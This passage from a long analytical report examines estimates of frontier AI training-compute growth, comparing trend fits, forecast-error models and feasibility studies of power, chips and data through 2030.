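where n is the number of models and k the number of quantities fitted. A lower score is better. Lohn gives a rule of thumb: a difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong. For the bent line that Lohn fitted in 2023, the difference was 32. The scores for Sevilla and Roldán's frontier models are in brackets below, after the most recent growth rate that each line implies. They can be compared only along a row, because the two rows use different data.

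| | Straight line | Kink | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two AlphaGo systems | 5.3x (222.4) | 4.2x (201.5) | 4.8x (203.2) |
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 5.3x (239.3) | 3.3x (201.4) | 4.4x (195.1) |

Both rows strongly favour a break over a straight line, so the evidence for a slowdown does not depend on AlphaGo. The recent growth rate is less certain. In the first row, the kink and the jump fit about equally well, but one gives 4.2x and the other 4.8x. In the second row, the jump fits better by 6.3 points. It can restart below AlphaGo Zero, so that system no longer flattens the later trend, giving a growth rate of 4.4x.

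The much-quoted 3.3x therefore has weaker support than the article's text suggests. Sevilla and Roldán describe the kinked line as the best fit when the two AlphaGo systems are included, but by their own scores a line with a jump fits better, as a footnote acknowledges. Including the two systems lowers the estimate to 3.3x only if the line must also be connected. The figure is still useful for showing how much a couple of defensible choices can change the estimate.

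### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Sevilla and Roldán used two other methods to check the fits. In tenfold cross-validation, they divided the models into ten groups, fitted the line to nine, measured its error on the tenth, and repeated this with each group left out in turn. An overcomplicated line tends to have larger errors on the group left out because it has fitted random variation in the other nine. In the bootstrap, they drew 1,000 new samples at random from the original data, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all, and refitted the line to each sample. The spread of the 1,000 slopes gives the interval. The bootstrap also shows how often one shape beats another, which is a good test of whether the result depends on a few models.

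The checks did not always agree. For frontier models without AlphaGo, the kink scored better than the straight line on BIC in every bootstrap sample, but it reduced the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51. For Google DeepMind's top models, a jump scored 34 points better than a straight line on BIC but slightly worse in cross-validation. Sevilla and Roldán therefore kept the straight line, which gave a rate of 4.9x, while a kink would have given 3.5x.

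For notable models as a whole, no break was clearly better than a straight line. A kink was preferred in 42% of the bootstrap samples and a jump in 46%. The estimated recent growth rate was 5.6x, with an interval from 3.9x to 107,494x. The interval was so wide because the best break in some samples fell as late as October 2023, so the slope after it depended on a few months of releases. Sevilla and Roldán concluded that they could not rule out an acceleration.

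Even ordinary cross-validation is a weak test of how well a trend line forecasts. The groups normally mix models from all years, so the line's estimate for a held-out model from 2019 draws on models from both 2018 and 2020, whereas a forecaster has no data from after the date being predicted.

### Six years of compounding

At 4.2x a year, compute grows about 5,500-fold in six years, and at 3.3x about 1,300-fold. If growth starts from Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the largest training run at the end of 2029 would use 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP at the faster rate and 6.5 × 10^28 at the slower one. At the slower rate, runs would reach 2.7 × 10^29 FLOP about 14 months later. That difference may be tolerable for a company building a data centre, but a regulator who expects a certain scale of model by a certain date would be wrong by more than a year.

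The reported interval does not capture this. Its lower end, 3.6x a year, gives growth of about 2,200-fold over six years, so the 1,300-fold figure falls below the interval. The 22,000-fold figure from the straight line falls above it. A bootstrap interval takes the sample, the dates and the shape of the line as given, and measures only how much the slope would vary with a different draw of models. The differences between the rows of the first table matter at least as much as the interval within any one row.

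Later fits have nonetheless stayed close to the original range. Epoch AI's refit of frontier models from 2018 onwards gave growth of 4.17x a year, with the middle 80% of bootstrap results between 3.74x and 4.62x. The result was nearly the same for the top 5, 10 or 15 models and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. By September 2025, the rate for notable models since 2010 in Epoch AI's database had moved from 4.1x to 4.4x. Data on computers implies a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year. In the refit, Epoch AI also found that training runs were getting longer by 1.53x a year, and multiplying the two rates gives 4.1x. The periods don't match exactly, but the agreement makes it unlikely that 4x is an accident of how Epoch AI chose its models.

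### Why the interval for a slope is not a prediction interval

Even if everyone agreed on the sample and the shape of the line, the interval of 3.6x to 4.9x would cover only the average growth rate in the past. Enough data would shrink the interval almost to nothing, but the size of the largest model in 2028 would still be uncertain.

Part of the reason is that individual models often fall far from the line. The cross-validation error of 0.53 for the frontier models means that a typical one is off by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. (This assumes base-ten logarithms, which the width of the slope intervals supports.) The interval for the line's slope, 4.9x to 5.7x, extends only about 8% either way.

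The line itself may also drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecast errors grow when someone extends an exponential trend in the cost of a technology. They replaced the straight line with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is the shock in year t, with mean zero and standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate, whereas on a fitted line a shock in one year has no effect on later years.

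To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes, and adds it τ times to the latest value. The forecast can then miss for two reasons:

- The estimate of μ is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake in each of τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². The contribution is K²τ²/m.
- New shocks arrive. There are τ of them, each with variance K², so they contribute K²τ.

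Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast error:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

An interval for the slope covers only the τ²/m part. If we use compute instead of cost and set K = 0.3 orders of magnitude, growth in a typical year is between half and twice its average. With m = 10 past changes and a horizon of τ = 4 years, uncertainty about the slope has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 4/√10 = 0.38. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.62 orders of magnitude, either way, which is a factor of about 4. The full formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(4 + 1.6) = 0.71, so the 90% range extends 1.17 orders of magnitude either way, a factor of about 15. For a central forecast of 10^28 FLOP, the range would be 2.4 × 10^27 to 4.2 × 10^28 with slope uncertainty alone and 7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^29 with the full formula.

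Even this range is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows K, when in practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same ten changes. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails, and the factor rises from 15 to about 20.

They also tested the formula on real data from 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen, chosen from a set of 66 that ranged from transistors to beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large. The fit improved when they let part of each shock carry over into the following year, so that a good year tends to follow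 a good year. With the carry-over that best matched their data, and K again treated as known, the range in the example widens to a factor of about 32.

There is no established value of K for training compute, but the same data suggest that 0.3 may not be too high. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relationship in two ways, and at growth of 4.2x a year the two fits imply a K of about 0.3 and 0.5 orders of magnitude. These values are extrapolated well beyond the data, because the fastest-improving technology they studied was DNA sequencing, where a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much each year.

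The larger doubt is whether a formula for costs applies to compute at all. Training compute depends on how much developers choose to spend, so it is more like the quantity of a good produced than the good's price. Farmer and Lafond warn that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth, and they give no error estimates for production. It also isn't obvious that shocks to compute accumulate. AlphaGo Zero was an enormous upward shock, and models over the next two years did not build on its level of compute. But a company that has spent a billion dollars on a data centre will probably use it for the next model too. As developers have moved from one-off experiments to permanent clusters, the random walk has become the more plausible description.

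One of Epoch AI's own projections shows how easily a range can be too narrow. In 2022, Epoch AI extended the trends from its database to 2080. It ran 10,000 simulations that varied the past growth rates and the date at which compute would return to its older, slower trend, but included no yearly shocks. For 2025, the median was 10^25.90 FLOP, about 8 × 10^25, with a range of 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is six times the median and more than three times the upper limit. If the projection was for January, half a year's growth would explain a factor of about two, but Grok 4 would still be above the range.

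### Damped trends

A wide interval allows for error in both directions. Research on forecasting suggests that the central figure may also need adjusting, because trends tend to weaken. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, studied 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. Earlier work on the same series had found that methods based on a linear trend typically overshot at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie added a damping factor φ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the trend at every step, so that the forecast h steps ahead is

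latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × latest trend

When φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged, and when it is lower, the forecast gradually levels off. Damping reduced the average error only slightly at one step ahead, from 8.7% to 8.3%, but by more at 18 steps, from 24.8% to 21.7%. In a later review of the field, Gardner found that a damped trend applied to every series was still difficult to beat, and *Why the damped trend works* reports that choosing a separate method for each series has not produced more accurate forecasts.

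Damping has a large effect on compute because the growth compounds. If annual growth starts from 4.2x and its logarithm shrinks by 5% each year, compute grows about 1,400-fold in six years instead of 5,500-fold. Putting AlphaGo back into the sample causes roughly the same reduction. If the logarithm shrinks by 10% a year, compute grows only about 425-fold, and annual growth falls to 2.1x by the sixth year.

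But nobody has shown that 5% or 10% is the right amount, and the detailed results are a reason not to damp by default. Most of the yearly series in a smaller sample that Gardner and McKenzie examined had strong trends. Their method damped only about a fifth of these, and on average it was no more accurate than a linear trend. The gains in accuracy came from monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends. A rival method that damped every trend produced forecasts well below the data when a trend was strong. Training compute, which has grown rapidly for well over a decade, looks more like the yearly series. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) recommends estimating the damping from the data rather than setting it by judgement.

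The history of compute offers support for both damped and undamped forecasts. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, so a damped forecast from 2017 would have beaten an undamped one. But the 2022 projection assumed a gradual return to slower growth, and it was too low.

### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

Sevilla and Roldán offered one more argument for growth of 4–5x a year. They started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and calculated how much compute each growth rate would have predicted for the two largest models known in 2024. The first three rows below are theirs. The other two extend the growth rates they found using only data up to June 2020.

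| | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| At 4x a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| At 5x a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| At 3.2x (notable models to June 2020) | 0.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| At 6.9x (frontier models to June 2020) | 7 × 10^25 | 27 × 10^25 |

The 4x and 5x rows come within a factor of two of both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The database that produced those rates already contained both models, so the match shows that the fitted rate is consistent with some of the points behind it, not that anyone could have predicted them. The match follows almost directly from the average growth rates, which were about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.3x from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

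The last two rows are a fairer test, and Sevilla and Roldán deserve credit for reporting the rates. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between 3.2x and 6.9x. In both cases the true value falls between the projections from these two rates, but for Gemini Ultra the lower projection is less than half the true value and the upper one is more than five times the true value. Most of the apparent precision of the 4–5x range comes from hindsight.

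The extrapolation was also helped by starting from GPT-3, which was close to the general trend. Starting instead from AlphaGo Zero, at about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, growth of 4x a year would have put the largest model of March 2023 at nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 14 times GPT-4's estimated compute. Sevilla and Roldán had a reason to exclude AlphaGo Zero, but a forecaster in 2018 could not have known how long its record would stand. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 could also easily be wrong by more than the factor of two between the projections from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x a year.

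Models released since May 2024 can be used to test the article's growth rate against data that was not available when it was written. Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra and came out 19 months later, a growth rate of 4.3x a year. That is within the article's range of four to five times a year and not far from the 5x on Epoch AI's current dashboard, but it comes from only one pair of models, and both compute figures are estimates.

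### A "baseline for expectations"

In the 2024 article, Sevilla and Roldán write almost entirely about past growth, but they discuss future growth in a few sentences. Near the beginning and again at the end, they recommend the 4–5x figure as a "baseline for expectations of growth in the future", before accounting for possible bottlenecks or speed-ups. In the conclusion, they add that the rate is "likely to hold in the near future" unless there are new bottlenecks or major breakthroughs.

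The baseline is a starting point for other people's forecasts. This is a sensible way to use a trend, and the record since publication supports it. Sevilla and Roldán name scarce data, electricity, chip production and investors' willingness to pay as obstacles they were still studying, and Epoch AI later added that training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. A policy paper that copies "4–5x a year" into a chart of the 2030s treats the baseline as a finished forecast and doesn't account for these obstacles.

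The word "likely" is closer to a forecast, but it has no probability attached and "the near future" has no end date. The condition weakens it further. If growth fell to 2x in 2027 because power stations were late, that would count as a new bottleneck, and if it rose to 8x because of a better training method, that would count as a breakthrough, so neither would contradict the sentence. Only a change in growth without any identifiable cause would clearly count against it, and people can usually find a cause after the fact.

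Epoch AI had been more explicit in its 2022 extrapolation, which opens with a note that it contains "projections, not predictions" and explains that it answers what past trends would imply if naively extended, not what anyone's best guess should be. Epoch AI did still use its own best guesses to weight three scenarios for how long fast growth would continue: 75% on about 8 more years, 20% on 12 and 5% on 18. The 2024 article has no such note, so readers have only the words "baseline" and "likely" to tell them whether its numbers are projections or predictions.

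## Studies of whether growth can continue to 2030

Sevilla and Roldán left shortages of data, electricity, chips and money for later work, and three studies deal with these obstacles. Scharre (2024) adjusted the trend line for rising costs and slower chip progress in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in March 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published that August, estimated the largest training run that physical limits would allow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, mainly argues that people should expect the trend to continue unless they have a good reason not to.

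The figures for 2030 differ by a factor of 15:

| Study | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre, trend unchanged | 2.8 × 10^29 | Extrapolation |
| Scharre, with cost and hardware limits | 1.9 × 10^28 | Projection |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 2 × 10^29 | Feasibility estimate |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 10^29 | Extrapolation, offered as the default forecast |

### Power, chips, data and latency

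In the August 2024 study, Epoch AI considered four inputs to a training run. For most of them, it estimated how much suppliers could provide by 2030, what share one developer could get, and how many operations that share would allow. The results are 80% ranges from simulations that used values the researchers chose from published evidence and their own guesses.

| Limit | Available to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
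|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To stay on a trend of 4x growth a year, the largest runs in 2030 would have to use 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

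Power is the tightest limit. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW. A run on the trend line in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 GW. US data centre capacity could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW of the total available for AI. If the largest developer got a third of that 30 GW and used four-fifths of its share for one run, that run would have 8 GW.

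That margin depends on the longer runs. If training still took about 72 days, as Llama's did, the run would need 17 GW, twice the central estimate of supply. A 5 GW campus would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP only if the run lasted more than 300 days. In 100 days it would reach about 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

Continuing the trend to 2030 would require nearly 20 million H100-equivalents training one model for six months. One developer might get a fifth of the world's supply, so the world would need about 100 million. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The obstacles were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself.

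Text alone would not provide enough data to keep training compute on trend. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web holds perhaps 500 trillion, about 30 times more. Developers get the best results when they enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data supports 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than half of the trend value. Images and video might allow runs ten times larger, if a model can learn from them anything it would have learned from text. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate, although it thought such data would probably help.

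The latency limit exists because some steps of training must happen one after another. Training processes data in batches and updates the model's parameters after each one. Within a batch, the data must pass through the model's layers in order, and chips have to exchange results at each layer. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the total delay grows. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a certain size, beyond which the extra data in each batch adds little. The resulting ceiling is at least 15 times above the trend, so latency hardly constrains growth before 2030.

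### What "likely feasible" means

The study concludes that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP "will likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. "Likely" here describes the chance that a developer could carry out such a run. The chance that one will is

P(run happens) = P(run is possible) × P(someone does it, if it is possible)

and the study covers only the first factor. If that is 80% and the second is 50%, the run has a 40% chance of happening. Epoch AI put the price of the necessary cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars and declared the decision to spend such sums outside its scope.

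Even the first factor may be lower than "likely" suggests. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10^29 is the midpoint of the range for power across linked sites. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical, there is about a 50% chance that power alone would permit a run that large, and the other limits can only reduce that chance. Elsewhere in the study, Epoch AI calls a scale-up of this size "very likely possible", which fits the range even less well. Epoch AI's defence is that its inputs were cautious, because it assumed that power supply would grow only as fast as utilities and analysts already expected, although a determined buyer could pay for new power stations.

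Events have so far supported the defence. Epoch AI now estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, as much as the 2024 study expected US data centres to have for AI in 2030. The newer figure covers the whole world, and some of those chips may not be plugged in yet. Chip supply has also grown faster than expected. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, while the 2024 study's assumptions about chip numbers and quality imply only 1.9x to 2.9x a year for new production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. At 3.3x a year, it would pass 100 million in late 2027.

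The study also correctly predicted that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, these were the bottlenecks in 2025.

### A curve that bends as costs rise

Scharre's projection starts from GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million in 2022. Compute for the largest models was doubling every 7 months, and the compute that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. Higher spending has to account for the difference:

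12/7 − 12/25.2 = 1.24 doublings a year

so costs double every 9.7 months. If nothing changes, the largest run costs $50 billion in 2030 and $8 trillion in 2036.

Scharre thought that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, and that cost growth would slow before it reached that level. The constrained projection therefore lengthens the doubling time for costs by 1.5 months every year. This replaces exponential growth with a power of time, roughly

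cost = $50 million × (1 + t/6.5)^5.5

where t is the number of years since 2022. Scharre then added a hardware limit. Chips improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035, as transistors approach the size of an atom.

| | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend unchanged: FLOP | 8.0 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^31 | 3.5 × 10^32 |
| Trend unchanged: cost | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
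| With limits: FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^29 |
| With limits: cost | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |

The 1.5-month figure is arbitrary, as Scharre says. The 2030 training run would cost $16 billion with a figure of 0.5 months and $2 billion with 2.5 months. The limits on spending and hardware may also be too strict. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put aggregate capital spending, by its measure, at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That money came from several companies and pays for much more than training, but it makes a ceiling of tens of billions a year for the largest firms look low. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis that allows for at least another 50-fold improvement in chips.

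It is too early to say which of the two curves is better. For 2025 they give about 7 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26, is closer to the lower curve, but it would be closer to the higher one if the true figure were 50% above that estimate.

Scharre's charts of the unchanged trend include a shaded band labeled "95 percent confidence interval", which is based on uncertainty in the past doubling time (between 5.7 and 8.6 months). By 2030 the band runs from 4.8 × 10^28 to 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP, a factor of about 50. Scharre's own constrained figure of 1.9 × 10^28 falls below it. An appendix lists three sources of uncertainty in the cost projections: the starting cost, the past growth rate, and whether the future will resemble the past. The band reflects only uncertainty in the growth rate, so it is a 95% range only if the trend holds.

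Scharre writes that the projections "are not intended as predictions", and the main policy advice doesn't depend on treating them as predictions. The advice is to start building a regulatory framework now, because laws take years to write and models 1,000 times the size of GPT-4 could arrive within that time. The models would arrive in 2028 if the trend continues unchanged and around 2030 if growth is constrained, and a legislature should probably start work now in either case.

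The advice on compute thresholds depends more on the numbers. In October 2023 the US government set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Scharre projected that the cost of a training run that size would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029 through better chips alone. A fixed threshold would gradually cover more developers, and a regulator who wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to keep raising it. Scharre also saw a case for leaving it unchanged, since better algorithms will let developers build more dangerous models with the same compute. How soon a regulator has to choose depends on the growth rate, so a projection without probabilities is less useful here.

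### Extrapolation as the default forecast

*AI in 2030* goes further than the other two studies. Epoch AI argues that forecasters should start by measuring recent growth and looking into its causes, then assume that it will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. As evidence, Epoch says that growth of 4x to 5x a year has lasted since 2010, undisturbed even by the invention of the transformer, and that an extrapolation made in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. It adds that companies are already building the next generation of clusters, which suggests that investors are willing to pay for growth until 2028.

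The clusters are the best evidence here because companies have committed money to them. The 2020 test is weaker than it appears because a forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between fitted rates of 3.2x and 6.9x.

The headline result is that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of today's largest, reaching about 10^29 FLOP. These figures agree only if the largest model in September 2025 had used 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 4, released two months earlier, had used an estimated five times that amount. Measured from Grok 4, a 1,000-fold increase would reach 5 × 10^29 FLOP, five times the stated total, and reaching 10^29 FLOP would take only a 200-fold increase.

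A cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion, or nearly 1% of US GDP, far less than the entire GDP that a run would cost in Lohn and Musser's calculation. The cluster would also need about 10 GW of power. Epoch AI is more cautious about power. It concedes that runs beyond the low gigawatts may be logistically out of reach by 2030, and says only that the largest should reach "multiple gigawatts". With 3 GW instead of 10, and everything else equal, the run would be less than a third as large.

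Epoch AI names three main reasons why growth might leave the trend:

- Society could change how it coordinates AI development, for instance because investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly.
- Chips or energy could run short.
- AI development itself could change, above all if AI takes over much of the research. This could push growth above the trend.

It mentions war, recession and a shift of clusters from training to serving users as well, but gives none of these a probability.

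The wording shifts between different kinds of claim. The summary opens with a projection of what will happen if current trends persist. A little later, a bold sentence says that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030", but the argument in the next sentence is only that continued growth is feasible. The introduction then says "we predict that, on current trends", which can be read as either a forecast or an extrapolation. The clearest statement, in the section on scale, is a loose forecast that "the likeliest outcome is that present trends mostly continue". If continued growth had a 40% chance, slower growth 35% and faster growth 25%, continuation would be the most likely outcome but would still probably not happen.

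The report's subtitle is *Extrapolating current trends*, but Epoch AI (2025) described it in a newsletter announcement as "forecasting AI's trajectory through 2030".

### How long one run can outgrow the world's supply of chips

A footnote in *AI in 2030* contains the material for a test of the trend. Epoch AI expected the total capacity of installed AI chips to grow 2.3x a year, about half as fast as training compute. It saw no conflict, because the largest runs used only about 2.5% of installed capacity and could take a larger share. But the share can't exceed 100%. If runs grow 4.5x a year, the share after t years is

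2.5% × (4.5 / 2.3)^t

and it reaches 100% when t = log(40) / log(1.957), which is about 5.5 years. Counting from September 2025, one training run would need every AI chip in the world by early 2031. At 4x a year that happens after 6.7 years, and at 5x after 4.8.

No developer will get every chip, so the real limit comes sooner. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that one run could use at most about 26% of the world's chips. A stricter ceiling is the entire share that one leading laboratory now has. Clawdbytes (2026), summarising Epoch AI's estimates, puts OpenAI at 10–15% of world capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how long runs growing 4.5x a year would take to reach each ceiling if world capacity grows 2.3x a year, as in the footnote, or 3.3x, as Emberson reports.

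| Share of world capacity in one run | Capacity grows 2.3x a year | Capacity grows 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (all of OpenAI's share) | 2.4 years (early 2028) | 5.2 years (late 2030) |
| 26% (the 2024 study's ceiling) | 3.5 years (early 2029) | 7.6 years (2033) |
| 100% | 5.5 years (early 2031) | 11.9 years (2037) |

The trend would reach a practical limit before 2030 under Epoch AI's 2025 figures. It would not reach that limit this decade under the newer growth rate, but the margin is smaller if training runs grow 5x a year, the rate on Epoch AI's current dashboard, because one lab's share would then last 3.9 years instead of 5.2.

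The faster column holds only if capacity keeps growing 3.3x a year. A dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computation each year, so spending on chips would have to grow about 2.2x a year. Capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 11% higher than in the quarter before, which is about 1.5x a year. If chip spending grew at that pace, purchases of computing power would grow about 2.3x a year, the rate in the slower column. One quarter is thin evidence, but it shows how much spending growth the faster column assumes.

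The calculation assumes that training runs stay the same length. A developer can also get more compute by running the same chips for longer, and since 2020 training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects this to end because a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, finishes with a better model than a very long run produces. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile and that the trend will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers then add chips no faster than before, compute growth will fall from 4.5x a year to 3.2x. *AI in 2030* cites reports that training had already settled at around two months, in which case nearly all further growth has to come from chips.

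**Larger sites.** The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3x a year, the same rate as the world total. At that rate, training runs confined to one site can't keep growing 5x a year unless they also get longer or more efficient. In late May 2026 the largest site was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of the world's capacity. Planned growth is slower, at 2.2x a year, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, though companies may yet announce larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at one site doubles only every 10 months, so much of the growth in computing power comes from more efficient chips.

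Developers would therefore have to link sites. A run of 10^29 FLOP that lasts 100 days at 40% utilisation needs about 29 million H100-equivalents, or nearly eight data centres the size of Hyperion. With 8-bit arithmetic, four would be enough. Google has already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but at about 1/2,000 of that scale.

**A larger share for the leading developers.** The five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking capacity from others. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year. But developers can gain from a larger share only once. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic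 to raise their shares quickly for a few years, after which further scaling would need "an economic transformation". It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

Each developer could also shift some compute from other research to its final training run, but it would then know less about how to train the model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which uses evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, finds that most R&D compute spending goes on experiments and other work before the final run.

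Training also competes for chips with serving paying customers. *AI in 2030* argues that this won't hold back training, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer, so a sensible developer will devote similar amounts of computation to each. But Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about 10x a year and supply only 3x to 4x. In a shortage like that, chips used for training can't earn money from customers today, so an even split will be harder to justify to investors.

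### Deliberate slowing

The condition "if trends continue" also assumes that nobody slows down on purpose. *AI in 2030* mentions tight regulation, but none of the three studies models a developer that has the chips, power and money for a larger training run and decides to wait.

A developer might wait until its safety work had caught up, or a law might require a pause between generations of models. The effect on the growth trend would depend on whether the delay happened once or with each generation.

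A single six-week delay would barely matter, because compute that grows 5x a year grows only 1.2x in six weeks, much less than the error in most estimates. A delay that recurs with every generation would matter more. Suppose each generation takes a year and uses five times the compute of the last. Adding 90 days stretches the cycle to 15 months and cuts growth to 5^(12/15), or 3.6x a year. After four years, compute has grown about 170-fold instead of 625-fold. The effect would be smaller if developers could start training the next model during the delay.

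If the largest training run of 2030 were smaller for this reason, that would count against the prediction in *AI in 2030* but not against the 2024 feasibility estimate.

### Whether a checked extrapolation is a forecast

There is a good case for calling Epoch AI's extrapolation a forecast. Someone who fits a trend, finds no known obstacle that should stop it, and tells others to plan on the result has done most of what a forecaster does. A forecast doesn't need a complicated model, and simple trends often beat elaborate ones. Epoch AI also says "we predict".

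The case against is that most of the checks were about whether growth can continue. Whether it will continue depends on investment, which *AI in 2030* calls the largest uncertainty. Its reasoning about investment is partly circular, because more compute produces better models, better models attract investment, and investment buys more compute. This cycle may well continue, but each step depends on the others, so the steps can't count as separate pieces of evidence. If revenue is lower than expected, the case for every step weakens.

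Checking obstacles one at a time also makes continued growth look more likely than it is. *AI in 2030* examines investment, data, power, chip production and latency, and concludes that none is clearly a barrier. If growth had a 90% chance of getting past each of these five obstacles, and they were independent, it would have only a 59% chance of getting past them all. They aren't independent, since an investment boom would fund both chips and power stations, so the combined chance would be higher. But readers can't tell whether Epoch AI believes it is 60% or 85%.

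On balance, *AI in 2030* contains a forecast and can fairly be judged as one. The checks made that forecast better informed than a bare trend line, but they don't show how likely it is to be right. If the largest run of 2030 uses 3 × 10^28 FLOP, the 2024 study could still be right that much larger runs were possible, and Scharre's constrained curve would be off by less than a factor of two. *AI in 2030* would be off by a factor of three on one of its headline figures and about seventeen on the other, and whether its forecast had failed would depend on what "mostly continue" meant.

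## The International AI Safety Reports

Epoch AI's trend figures also appear in the International AI Safety Reports, a series that governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. About 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominate its advisory panel. The writers summarise research for policymakers but don't recommend policies. They published an interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in May 2024, and the first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026.

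All three contain claims about future training compute, and the 2026 edition contains three that don't agree:

| Where | Condition | Claim | Source given | How likely the condition is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Recent trends continue | 40x to 100x the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026 | None | Not stated |
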